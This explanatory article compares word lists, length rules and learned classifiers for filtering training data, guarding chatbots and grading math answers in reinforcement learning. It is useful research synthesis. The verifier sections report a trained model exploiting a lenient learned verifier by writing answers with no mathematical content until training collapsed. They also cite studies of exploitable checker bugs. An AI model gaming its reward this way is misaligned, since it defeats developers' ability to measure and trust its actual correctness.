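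DeepMind's MassiveText, the web collection behind its 2021 model Gopher, added rules based on word count, the presence of very common words, and repetition. Hugging Face's FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token dataset, combines rules from MassiveText and Google's earlier C4 dataset. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) started with more than fifty candidate filters and kept a small number. *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes a dataset built from FineWeb, gives the thresholds for three rules that FineWeb added. These rules delete a page if no more than 12% of its lines end with punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters.

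A web page with a recipe might have a title, six short ingredient lines such as "200 g flour", and four steps of one full sentence each. C4's rules delete the title and the ingredients because they don't end with punctuation. That leaves four sentences, one below the minimum, so C4 deletes the whole page. The page passes FineWeb's three rules, since 4 of its 11 lines (36%) end with punctuation and 7 (64%) are short. But if the recipe has eight ingredients, 9 of its 13 lines (69%) are short, and FineWeb deletes it too.

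### How much good text do the quality rules discard?

Penedo and colleagues tested C4's rules on the snapshot C4 came from. They trained small models that differed only in their training data and compared them on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene.

| C4 rule | Tokens removed |
|---|---|
| Lines must end with punctuation | About 30% |
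| Limits on word length | 4.3% |
| No curly brackets | 2.8% |
| No "lorem ipsum", JavaScript notices or cookie policies | Under 0.5% each |
| All of these except end punctuation | About 7% |

The punctuation rule produced the largest gain of any single rule, but the other rules together produced a larger gain and removed less than a quarter as much text. FineWeb therefore leaves the punctuation rule out and includes a much milder version among its own three rules. HellaSwag consists of tidy sentences, so it probably favors rules that keep them. A benchmark of recipes or song lyrics might have ranked the rules differently.

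Token counts don't show the quality of the deleted text, which Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) measured for an NVIDIA dataset in *Nemotron-CC*. They applied the rules from C4 and MassiveText, plus a perplexity filter, to 13 Common Crawl snapshots. They used a learned classifier that rates educational value to identify high-quality tokens before and after filtering.

| Tokens | Before the filters | After the filters | Removed |
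|---|---|---|---|
| Rated high-quality | 127 billion | 104 billion | 18% |
| All others | 1,677 billion | 1,276 billion | 24% |

The filters were only about 1.3 times as likely to remove a lower-rated token as a highly rated one. They deleted 424 billion tokens but raised the share of high-quality text only from 7.0% to 7.5%. Su and colleagues therefore stopped filtering text that their classifiers rated highly but kept filtering the rest. They report that this increased the supply of high-quality text without lowering the trained models' accuracy.

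The 18% depends on how the classifier measures quality. It scores text on how educational it is, so a helpful forum reply or a good short story may get a low score, and losing such pages counts as a success in the table. Classifiers also usually remove far more than rules do. Su and colleagues note that the learned filters used for two leading datasets, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, removed around 90% of the data.

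Other datasets lose similar amounts to quality rules. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that 24% of the pages left after language filtering failed its quality filters. Losses can carry over from one dataset to the next. *GneissWeb* starts from FineWeb, so the page with eight ingredients can't appear in it unless another copy survived.

The most direct way to check a filter is to train one model on the text it keeps and another on the text it deletes. Penedo and colleagues did this for a different step, which removed near-duplicate pages across all snapshots. In one old snapshot, the step kept about a tenth of the text, and that tenth was worse training material than the text it deleted. The kept text contained more advertisements and lists of keywords. None of the tests of length and punctuation rules described here included this comparison.

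### C4's word list

C4's list of bad words was originally compiled to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete, where wrongly blocking a word does almost no harm. C4 deletes any page that contains even one listed word, such as "sex". Dodge and colleagues published C4 with and without this step, so researchers can calculate what the list removed.

| | Pages | Tokens | Tokens per page |
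|---|---|---|---|
| C4 without the word list | 395 million | 198 billion | 501 |
| C4 with the word list | 365 million | 156 billion | 427 |
| Removed by the list | 30 million | 42 billion | 1,400 |

The list removed 8% of pages but 21% of tokens, because the deleted pages were on average more than three times as long as the ones that stayed. Longer pages have more chances to contain a listed word. If one appears by chance once in every 10,000 words, a 400-word page has a 4% risk of deletion and a 4,000-word page has a 33% risk. A list that deletes a page after one match therefore also acts as a loose maximum length, and disproportionately removes long articles, reports and stories.

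Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 deleted pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics. Some of the remaining 69% of pages may still have been deleted correctly, since a page in a medical cluster can contain something offensive.

The filter was more likely to remove pages that mention sexual orientation than pages that mention race or ethnicity. In a sample of 50 deleted pages, the researchers judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be non-offensive or non-sexual. Most of the deletions in this small sample removed the kind of content the filter targeted, but the rest included pages about same-sex marriage and dating.

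The best-known result is that the blocklist removed very different shares of pages from different dialects of English. A classifier assigned each page to its most likely dialect.

| Variety of English | Pages removed by the list |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

Dodge and colleagues recommended that developers stop using blocklists to build datasets from web pages. C4 was already widely used by then, and Penedo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it was still often included in training data, citing Meta's first LLaMA model as an example.

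### How reliable are the dialect figures?

The dialect classifier learned from 60 million tweets and US census data, and web pages are very different from tweets. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran the same classifier on C4 and had native speakers check its labels. The speakers found identifiable features of African American English (the paper's term is African American Language) in 45% of the pages that the classifier rated 50% to 60% likely to contain it, and in only 23% of those it rated more than 90% likely. Many of the wrongly labelled pages were lists of search terms or the names of artists such as Lil Wayne.

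The 42% figure therefore describes a mixed group of pages, many of which contain no African American English. The counts in *Data Caricatures* imply a similar removal rate of 37%, but they come from the same classifier and share its errors. Better evidence comes from a second program, which detects 17 grammatical constructions, such as the missing "is" in "he at home". The word list lowered the frequency of all 17. The list almost certainly removes African American English disproportionately, but nobody knows by how much.

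African American English is rare in training data mainly for reasons other than the word list. The dialect classifier assigned 0.11% of C4's pages to it without the list and 0.07% with the list. The share was 0.03% in FineWeb, which filters out adult pages by their web addresses, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, where a classifier selects for educational value. Deas and colleagues tested 16 learned filters for language, toxicity and quality, and 13 of them were more likely to remove African American English than mainstream white English. Replacing the word list with one of these filters could easily make the imbalance worse.

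The list had some of its intended effect, as the native speakers judged a smaller share of pages to be inappropriate or stereotyped in the filtered version than in the unfiltered one. But they considered 29% of the remaining pages inappropriate for a model to imitate, and many of these contained a listed word with altered spelling or asterisks. The speakers rarely agreed on this question, so the percentage is only a rough guide.

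### Which people do filters remove?

Most companies no longer describe their filters in enough detail for outsiders to reproduce them. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found a trend toward less disclosure, so it isn't clear how many current models rely on word lists. They also tested seven published filters on samples of Common Crawl's August 2024 snapshot. They looked up the gender and origin of every person named in the text in Wikidata, an open database, and counted how many mentions each filter would remove. The results for five of the seven filters appear here. "Post-colonial" is the paper's own category and includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

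| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase, a list of slurs | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxicity classifier from the Dolma dataset | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Classifier for similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Classifier for similarity to pages shared on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

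C4's blocklist removed mentions of women nearly twice as often as mentions of men. Part of the gap reflects what the text was about, since the most frequently removed occupation among Western women was pornographic actor. Other matches look accidental. The five most common matches for C4's list include "dick", which is also a man's name, and Hatebase's include "married to". These figures count single sentences, but C4 deletes the whole page containing a match, so its real losses would be larger.

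The last two filters screen for quality rather than harm, and they cannot replace a harm filter. The Wikipedia classifier kept 85% of all sentences but 90.5% of those that the word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged.

### The 2026 audit

In a follow-up, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to transgender people and to guardrail models, the learned classifiers that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs. They ran four training-data filters and three guardrail models over sentences from the same Common Crawl snapshot. The filters were C4's word list, Hatebase, Dolma's classifier and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. The guardrail models were Meta's Llama Guard 3, the research model MD-Judge and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, each with about 8 billion parameters. The table shows the share of sentences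 each system flagged, grouped by the people mentioned.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Hatebase | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma's classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
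| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

It would be easy to misread the first row as saying that C4's list deletes three-quarters of all sentences about transgender people. The paper calculated these rates on a set of 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged. On all mentions of named people, the same list removed between 1.6% and 4.2%. (The description of the set can't be quite right either. If at least one filter had flagged every sentence, the four filters' rates for any group would add up to at least 100%, and for cisgender mentions they add up to 77%.)

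In a set selected this way, a difference between groups can appear even when the word list flags the same share of sentences about each group. Suppose several filters scan 1,000 sentences about each group, and the list flags 10 of each. The other filters flag 3 more sentences about transgender people and 11 more about cisgender people. The list has then flagged 10 of the 13 selected sentences about transgender people (77%) and 10 of the 21 about cisgender people (48%), almost exactly the published figures. The guardrail models' rates could shift for the same reason, because the flags from two of them agree fairly well with the list's.

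For women, the earlier benchmark found a similar gap among all mentions, so that result is better supported. No such check exists for transgender people. The closest evidence is Dodge and colleagues' finding on sexual orientation, which makes a real difference plausible but doesn't measure its size.

The most extreme rates are for sentences that mention Central America or its people. C4's list flagged 99.3% of them, Qwen3Guard 98.7% and Llama Guard 95.9%, while Dolma's classifier flagged 8.1%. Stranisci and colleagues interpret this as over-flagging a marginalized group. Rates so close to 100% may instead mean that many of the sentences came from a few similar pages, such as adult sites that sort videos by nationality. In that case, the systems were mostly flagging sexual text, and the sample contained little else about Central America.

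Stranisci and colleagues measured agreement between systems with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two systems agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree.

| Pair of systems | Kappa |
|---|---|
| C4's word list and Llama Guard 3 | 0.25 |
| C4's word list and MD-Judge | 0.50 |
| C4's word list and Qwen3Guard | 0.50 |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 0.30 |
| Llama Guard 3 and MD-Judge | 0.34 |
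| MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard | 0.60 |

MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed more closely with a fixed list of words than with Llama Guard. A group whose pages the list deletes from training data may therefore meet similar blocks when the finished model is in use. The agreement doesn't prove that MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard respond to single words, because sexual text usually contains sexual words, and a model that classified every sentence by its meaning would also agree with the list to some extent.

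Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrail models flagged, which gives a precision of 11.5% for the filters and 8.7% for the guardrail models. Neither figure applies to ordinary web text, because the researchers chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and a sentence that only one system flags is less likely to be harmful than one they all flag. The task was also unfamiliar to the guardrail models, since their developers trained them to judge messages in a conversation, not stray sentences from web pages.

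The students agreed with each other on 85% of decisions, with a kappa of 0.46, and some of their reasons conflict. They judged that an advertisement for webcam performers should be removed because it treats sex workers as objects, but that an advertisement for escorts in Hyderabad should be kept because removing it would make sex workers less visible. In other cases the filter was plainly wrong. Dolma's classifier flagged a description of how doctors examine warts, and a student pointed out that people with the condition would lose health information.

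The students' verdicts also weaken Stranisci and colleagues' conclusion that the filters miss harm in areas such as privacy and intellectual property. Among 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, each guardrail model classified between 3,921 and 10,800 as unsafe. If people would keep nine in ten of the sentences that guardrail models flag, many of these are probably false positives.

### A blocklist for dangerous biology

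*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a project by the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and others, used a word list for a much narrower purpose. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and so undo its training to refuse dangerous requests. The researchers therefore tried to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. They tested this with questions on what they call biothreat-proxy knowledge, which is biology related to biological weapons but harmless in itself.

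A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers on the target subjects. The researchers kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences in their labelled papers came from the target subjects rather than general biology. The final list has 6,178 terms, such as "filoviruses" and "viral assembly", but also "bioinformatics". A page needs at least two of them to trigger the filter, which makes long pages less likely to trigger it by chance. In the earlier example of a listed word that appears once in every 10,000 words, requiring two matches would lower the risk for a 4,000-word page from 33% to 6%.

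On labelled test documents, most of them scientific, the blocklist had a recall of 98% and a precision of 58%, which implies that it flagged about half of the harmless documents. Precision fell to 44% when the test included web pages that the blocklist had flagged and another model had labelled.

O'Brien and colleagues therefore added a second stage, like the confirmation step described earlier for live guardrails. A small classifier, ModernBERT, runs only on the documents the list catches and selects which to delete. The table shows the share of documents removed from 500 billion tokens of web text and from a later phase of 50 billion tokens, half of them from more specialized sources such as academic papers.

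| Filter | Main phase | Later phase |
|---|---|---|
| Word list alone | 8.42% | 9.36% |
| Word list, then classifier with a threshold of 0.0105 | not given | 4.96% |
| Word list, then classifier with a threshold of 0.5 | 0.94% | 2.02% |

At the lower threshold, which the researchers used for their main two-stage filter, the classifier released 47% of the documents the list had caught in the later phase. That threshold is very cautious, because a document stays out even if its score is just above 1%. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would release 78% of the list's hits in the later phase and 89% in the main phase. The share of the list's deletions that count as mistakes therefore depends heavily on how much risk the developer accepts.

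The researchers trained a separate model with 6.9 billion parameters on each version of the data. The biothreat-proxy score is the average across two question formats, and random guessing would give 25%. MMLU is a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, and the last column averages the MMLU score with scores on three other general tests.

| Main phase | Later phase | Biothreat-proxy score | MMLU | General average |
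|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 39.7% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| List | List | 29.9% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| List | List and classifier | 30.4% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 30.5% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
| List and classifier | List | 31.0% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

The strict filter, which uses the list alone in both phases, removed about two-thirds of the model's proxy knowledge above chance and lowered its MMLU score by 1.7 points. Using the classifier in the later phase raised the proxy score by only half a point and eliminated nearly all of the MMLU loss. The second stage therefore seems worthwhile, especially since building it and running it in both phases took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. But the gaps between the four filtered models are small, and there is only one model per row, so their exact order may be due to chance. Most of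 the two-stage model's lead in the general average comes from LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. That score also rose by 8 to 10 points after extra training on multiple-choice questions, so it isn't a stable measure of general knowledge.

EleutherAI's blog post *Deep Ignorance* says the team was surprised that deleting almost a tenth of the data did so little damage, and came to see filtering too little as a more common concern than filtering too much. The general scores support this for average performance, but they are much weaker evidence about which subjects or groups of people are affected. A model could lose much of its knowledge of harmless virology, or most of a dialect, without a visible change in its score on a test of everyday reasoning. Deas and colleagues point out that the standard language benchmarks are unlikely to contain any African American English.

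The effects of filtering were hard to reverse. O'Brien and colleagues retrained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related papers, and the models still scored below the unfiltered one. But the filtered models could still use information supplied in a prompt. When the prompt contained a passage with the answer, they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model.

Word lists may be less effective at preventing offensive language than at removing factual knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful answers than models trained with it. They suggest that deleting documents works for precise facts because those come from a small number of documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness needs no precise knowledge and can emerge from almost any text. If they are right, even a perfectly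 accurate version of C4's list would have done little to make a model polite.

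## When do cheap rules beat learned classifiers?

Grading mathematical answers offers the most direct comparison, because a rule and a learned model can both do the same job of deciding whether a final answer is equivalent to a reference solution. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of verifier on a fixed set of answers, then used them to compute rewards in training. The rules were almost always right when they accepted an answer, but training usually produced a better model when a learned verifier was added. The exception was a verifier that the researchers had tuned to be more accurate, which the model being trained learned to fool.

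### Rules and models as graders

The researchers ran three rule-based verifiers on answers that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model, gave to problems from four training sets. GPT-4o's verdicts served as ground truth and agreed closely with human annotators on a sample of 1,000. The table gives each rule's recall, which here means the share of correct answers it accepts.

| Verifier | Math | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average |
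|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 86% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 92% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 93% |

About 99% or more of the answers that the rules accepted were correct. The paper's headline figure, that rules wrongly reject 14% of correct answers, matches the average for VERL, which mostly compares strings. The other two rules can interpret mathematical notation and wrongly reject only 7% or 8% of correct answers. Typical correct answers that get rejected are "45°" when the reference solution is π/4, and a formula written out in full when the reference uses a symbol for it.

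Recall was lower on answers from stronger models, which Huang and colleagues attribute to harder problems that only those models solve. Recall was much lower outside mathematics. On WebInstruct-Verified, a dataset that includes physics and finance, the three rules accepted between 35% and 58% of correct answers.

The researchers built a hybrid verifier to recover some of the lost answers. The rule checks every answer first, and a learned model then checks only those the rule rejects, so an answer earns a reward if either accepts it. On DeepscaleR, adding an untuned model with 1.5 billion parameters to Math-Verify raised recall from 93.5% to 96.8% and lowered precision from 99.5% to 98.6%.

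Tuning the same small model on about 20,000 grading examples raised its average recall from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73% on answers that the rule had rejected. It was now the better verifier by both measures.

The researchers then tested each verifier by using it to train Qwen2.5-7B, and recorded the best result from each run. The first two columns are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, and the third is the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. General-verifier is a small grading model that another team had tuned.

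| Verifier used in training | Trained on DeepscaleR | Trained on Skywork-OR1 | Trained on WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rule alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rule, then untuned model | 57.3 | not given | not given |
| Rule, then general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Rule, then the researchers' tuned model | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

The untuned hybrid beat the rule by 2.3 points and made training take 25.7% longer. Each entry comes from a single run, so a gap of that size could partly be luck, but general-verifier also beat the rule on all three datasets. Its advantage was largest on the science data, where the rule rejected more than half of the correct answers. The researchers' tuned verifier barely beat the rule on the first dataset and did clearly worse on the other two. On the science data, the model trained with it ended slightly below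 its starting point.

### Why did the more accurate verifier do worse?

After about 450 training steps on DeepscaleR, the reward from the tuned verifier rose sharply, but GPT-4o marked fewer answers from the same run as correct. The verifier accepted certain answers with no mathematical content, and the model learned to exploit this, writing more and more of them until training collapsed. The score of 55.6 is the peak before that collapse.

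A verifier's error rate on a fixed test may not hold during training, because training changes which answers the model writes. Suppose a verifier always accepts some kind of empty answer, and the model starts out writing one in every 10,000 attempts. A test set of 2,000 answers will probably contain none. Each training step in this study used 8,192 answers, so about one per step would be empty, and it would earn full reward even on a problem that the model can't solve. If each step raises the odds of an empty answer by 2%, such answers make up only 0.5% of the total after 200 steps but half of it after 465. Apart from the 8,192 answers per step, these numbers are invented, but they show why a run can look healthy for hundreds of steps.

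The rule's mistakes do less damage because most of them are rejections of correct answers. If a rule rejects "45°" for π/4, the model loses a reward it deserved and may learn to write its angles in radians, but it can't gain anything by triggering that mistake more often. Accepting a wrong answer, by contrast, encourages the model to repeat it.

Later work supports this distinction. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compared seven flawed verifiers with an exactly computable reward. Training on one that was too lenient reduced the true reward in every repeated run, and a second lenient verifier caused a larger drop. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derived conditions under which a verifier's reward rises while correctness falls, and reproduced the effect in a language model.

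Huang and colleagues also found that the model did not exploit one learned verifier, xVerify-3B. During training, the average reward from the xVerify hybrid stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. xVerify-3B is a discriminative verifier, meaning it gives a verdict without first writing out any reasoning. They suggest that written reasoning creates more ways for an answer to influence the verdict.

The untuned model was also easy to fool in a separate test with answers designed to mislead verifiers, so its good result is less reassuring than it looks. The researchers suspect Qwen2.5-7B was too weak to find the flaws. If so, a stronger model might find them.

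### Answers that can take many forms

Competition problems often have a single number as the answer, which a rule can check easily. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) studied problems whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. They used three different verifiers to train Qwen3-4B-Base on DeepscaleR and on Principia, their own collection of these harder problems. Scores are averages over eight tests. Before this training, the model scored 13.3.

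| Training data | Math-Verify (rule) | General-verifier (small, tuned) | GPT-OSS-120B (large, untuned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepscaleR | 28.7 | 29.9 | 30.5 |
| Principia | 16.3 | 9.5 | 31.8 |

On DeepscaleR, the choice of verifier changed the result by less than two points, similar to the gap Huang and colleagues found. On Principia, the large model led the rule by more than 15 points. The rule often fails to match complicated expressions that are equal, for instance when one has a product over *n* and the other has it over *m*.

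The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B led just as clearly on tests with numerical answers. On the AIME 2024 competition, it scored 22.7%, while the model trained with the rule scored 5.5%. The Principia comparison alone could favor GPT-OSS-120B, which also wrote those problems and their reference solutions.

General-verifier did well in Huang and colleagues' experiments, but in Aggarwal and colleagues' experiments it left the model worse than before training, with its AIME 2024 score falling from 12.5% to 0.4%. The model appears to have exploited the verifier, although Aggarwal and colleagues did not test for this. In the earlier experiments, a rule judged answers first and the answers were mostly simpler, so a learned verifier's good result on one dataset is weak evidence that it will do well on another.

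A smaller experiment qualifies the claim that rules accept almost no wrong answers. The researchers collected 168 answers on which Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed, and human annotators agreed with o3 on 94% of them. The sample leaves out every answer on which the two graders agreed, so the remaining 6% isn't Math-Verify's overall accuracy. The published figures imply that Math-Verify accepted 93 of the 168 answers and that only 5 of those 93 were correct. Rules can therefore wrongly accept complicated answers too. The sample doesn't show how often this happens, because the researchers deliberately drew half of it from answers that the rule accepted and o3 rejected.

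### Filtering text about weapons

Static scores also misled researchers at Anthropic, though no model was trying to fool their filter. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data. The method that needed the least compute measured how densely a document mentioned names from a list. The others were fastText (a very small classifier based on words and word pairs), a comparison of perplexity between two language models, a small fine-tuned language model, and the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions.

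The researchers had no labelled documents, so they had Claude write harmful and harmless ones. On these, the prompted Sonnet reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.96, and the fine-tuned model reached 0.94. The researchers did not score name matching this way because they had designed the name list to catch only part of the target.

Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole training collection, so the fine-tuned classifier did the first pass. The researchers then trained new language models on data from three filters: the classifier alone, the classifier plus the name list, and the classifier with Sonnet checking the documents it flagged. Adding the name list did not consistently improve the results, perhaps because the classifier already caught most of the documents that mention those names. The filter failed when Sonnet was added, and models trained on its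 data scored slightly higher on questions about dangerous knowledge than models trained on unfiltered data.

Chen and colleagues suggest that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones on which Sonnet had scored best. They chose the fine-tuned model alone. Filtering with it lowered accuracy on the dangerous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. They found no significant loss on harmless tests.

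This is evidence against adding a name list to a good classifier, but it doesn't show how well a list would work by itself, because the researchers didn't train a model on data from name matching alone. In *Deep Ignorance*, a list of technical terms removed much of the target knowledge without a classifier, but it also deleted far more text.

### Choosing the longest examples

Length has worked better as a rule for choosing examples for instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to answer requests. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) selected the 1,000 examples with the longest responses from Alpaca, a set of 52,000 machine-written examples. They trained Llama-2-7B on these and compared it with models trained on either the 1,000 examples that GPT-3.5 had rated highest or LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples curated by hand.

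GPT-4 preferred the length-based model's answers to the LIMA model's in 46.3% of comparisons and the LIMA model's in 28.3%. The two models' answers were similar in length, so judges' frequent preference for long answers can't explain the result. People also preferred the length-based model to one trained on all of Alpaca in 71% of 425 comparisons. GPT-3.5 had given most of the longest examples only 3.5 out of 5, so the learned filter would have discarded them.

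The advantage depended on the setting. *Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2024) compared length and three learned methods with random selection in more than 60 configurations. No method beat random selection consistently, although DEITA did so on a single benchmark. Another method, Cherry, looked best for choosing 5,000 examples from the Dolly dataset but came last for choosing 10,000. The learned methods were also expensive. The table compares the cost of running each one on a whole dataset with the cost of simply training on that dataset.

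| Dataset | GPT-3.5 ratings | Cherry | DEITA | Training on everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evol-Instruct | $50 | $427 | $130 | $216 |
| FLAN (subset) | $21 | $188 | $57 | $29 |
| Alpaca | $13 | $111 | $34 | $16 |
| Dolly | $4 | $32 | $10 | $5 |

Cherry always cost more than training on the full dataset, and DEITA did in three of four cases. Sorting by length and choosing at random both cost almost nothing, so length is worth using only if it beats random selection on the task.

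Larger experiments give mixed results for learned selection. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) found that almost no method clearly beat random choice on datasets of about a million examples, and that token length was a better measure of quality than more elaborate scores. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) selected up to 2.5 million examples from a pool of 5.8 million. Many methods did worse than random selection, but a relatively simple learned method, which compares a language model's internal representations of the examples, consistently beat the more complex ones.

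Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, used response length to choose questions for training a reasoning model. They had a language model answer every candidate question and kept the questions that drew the longest replies. For each selection method, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples and averaged its scores on eight benchmarks.

| How they chose the questions | Mathematics questions | Code questions | Science questions |
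|---|---|---|---|
| Longest replies from GPT-4.1-mini | 41.9 | 40.5 | 35.9 |
| Longest replies from GPT-4.1-nano | 39.4 | 42.2 | 35.6 |
| Longest replies from GPT-4o-mini | 6.8 | 40.8 | 34.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini's rating of difficulty | 35.5 | 43.0 | 33.5 |
| Best fastText classifier | 35.6 | 40.5 | 35.1 |
| Random | 35.2 | 39.7 | 33.8 |

Filtering by length beat the best fastText classifier by more than six points in mathematics. Its lead in science was under a point, and in code a difficulty rating came first.

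The length rule took more compute than fastText here, because a language model had to answer every question before the lengths could be compared. fastText needs almost no compute to judge a question. The length rule also failed badly in one case, when using replies from GPT-4o-mini lowered the mathematics score to 6.8, far below random choice. The filter may have selected questions that were broken or that sent the model into repetition, since both can produce long replies.

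Long replies are probably useful for choosing questions because they indicate difficulty. Selecting answers by length did not help. In mathematics, keeping the longer half of the answers to each question gave 40.5, compared with 41.6 for a random half.

### Characters per token

A rule can be extremely accurate when it targets an unusual form of text. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) flags encoded prompts by their average number of characters per token, using the tokenizer that the language model already uses. On about 20,000 ordinary English prompts and 102,000 encoded copies, the filter's accuracy was between 99.7% and 99.9%, depending on the tokenizer, and its F1 was between 0.991 and 0.997. With the same tokenizers, this average is much worse at separating encoded text from ordinary Chinese and Arabic.

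The paper gives no separate false positive rate, and five of every six test prompts were encoded, so accuracy mostly reflects performance on encoded prompts. An accuracy of 99.7% means about 365 errors. If every error were an ordinary prompt flagged by mistake, the false positive rate would be 1.8%. If one prompt in a thousand were encoded, precision would then be about 5%. The true false positive rate is probably lower. The researchers also set the thresholds on the same data they used for testing, so performance on new prompts may be somewhat worse.

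### A formula for the cost of a check

To compare a rule with a classifier, we need to express both kinds of error and the cost of running the check in the same units. As in the precision formula, b is the base rate, and r and f are the guardrail's recall and false positive rate. Let M be the cost of missing an unacceptable text, W the cost of wrongly blocking an acceptable one, and c the cost of running the check once.

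```
cost per text = c + b × (1 - r) × M + (1 - b) × f × W
```

Suppose a help desk receives a million messages, of which 0.5% are unacceptable. A rule catches 50% of the unacceptable messages, wrongly blocks 2% of the acceptable ones and costs nothing to run. A classifier catches 90%, wrongly blocks 1% and costs a tenth of a cent per message. Each wrongly blocked message costs the company five cents. These numbers are invented. The last row of the table assumes that the two checks make independent errors.

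| Check | Total cost if a miss costs $1 | Total cost if a miss costs 10 cents |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5,000 | $500 |
| Rule | $3,495 | $1,245 |
| Classifier | $1,998 | $1,548 |
| Rule, with the classifier confirming its hits | $2,782 | $307 |

When a miss costs a dollar, the classifier is the best choice, and it would still beat the rule alone if it cost up to a quarter of a cent per message. When a miss costs ten cents, combining the rule and the classifier is cheapest because the combination blocks very few harmless messages and runs the classifier on only 2.2% of traffic. At that cost, the rule alone beats the classifier alone, but having no check beats both.

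Building a classifier also costs money. If collecting labels, training and testing cost $3,000, and the classifier saves about $1,500 per million messages compared with the rule, it recovers that cost after two million messages.

### Conditions that favor a rule

A rule is most likely to beat a learned classifier when the target is defined by its form. Characters per token works for detecting encoded text because encoding changes how text splits into tokens, and a checksum works for detecting card numbers because issuers build it into the number. But rules can fail even when the target has a strict form. In the Principia answers, the same matrix or inequality can appear in so many notations that a large language model judged equivalence far better than a rule did.

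Having few labels is also a reason to use a rule, since a developer can write a list of names or sort by length without labelled examples. But in Anthropic's experiment, the researchers began with no labels, generated some with a language model, and still found that a fine-tuned classifier was their best filter. GPT-OSS-120B graded the Principia answers without any tuning for the task. Without enough labels, a developer also can't measure a rule's error rates and may not find out how bad it is.

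The third condition is that the checked model learns from the check, as it does in reinforcement learning. The formula treats r and f as fixed, but they no longer are once a model earns reward by changing them. Rules have an advantage here because their mistakes are usually false rejections. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) makes the related point that the soundness of a learned verifier is "empirical rather than guaranteed".

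Rules can also be exploited. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) studied realistic bugs in checkers for mathematics, JSON and code, and found that simple search and learning methods could exploit them to get high rewards for wrong answers. A strong learned verifier can also resist exploitation. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), exploitation of a judge that agreed with a reference panel 92% of the time showed no upward trend during training. When people rather than models adapt to the check, a word list may be the weakest option, as the disguised phrases on Twitch showed. In either case, a developer should keep grading samples with a stronger independent judge during training, as Huang and colleagues did at each checkpoint.

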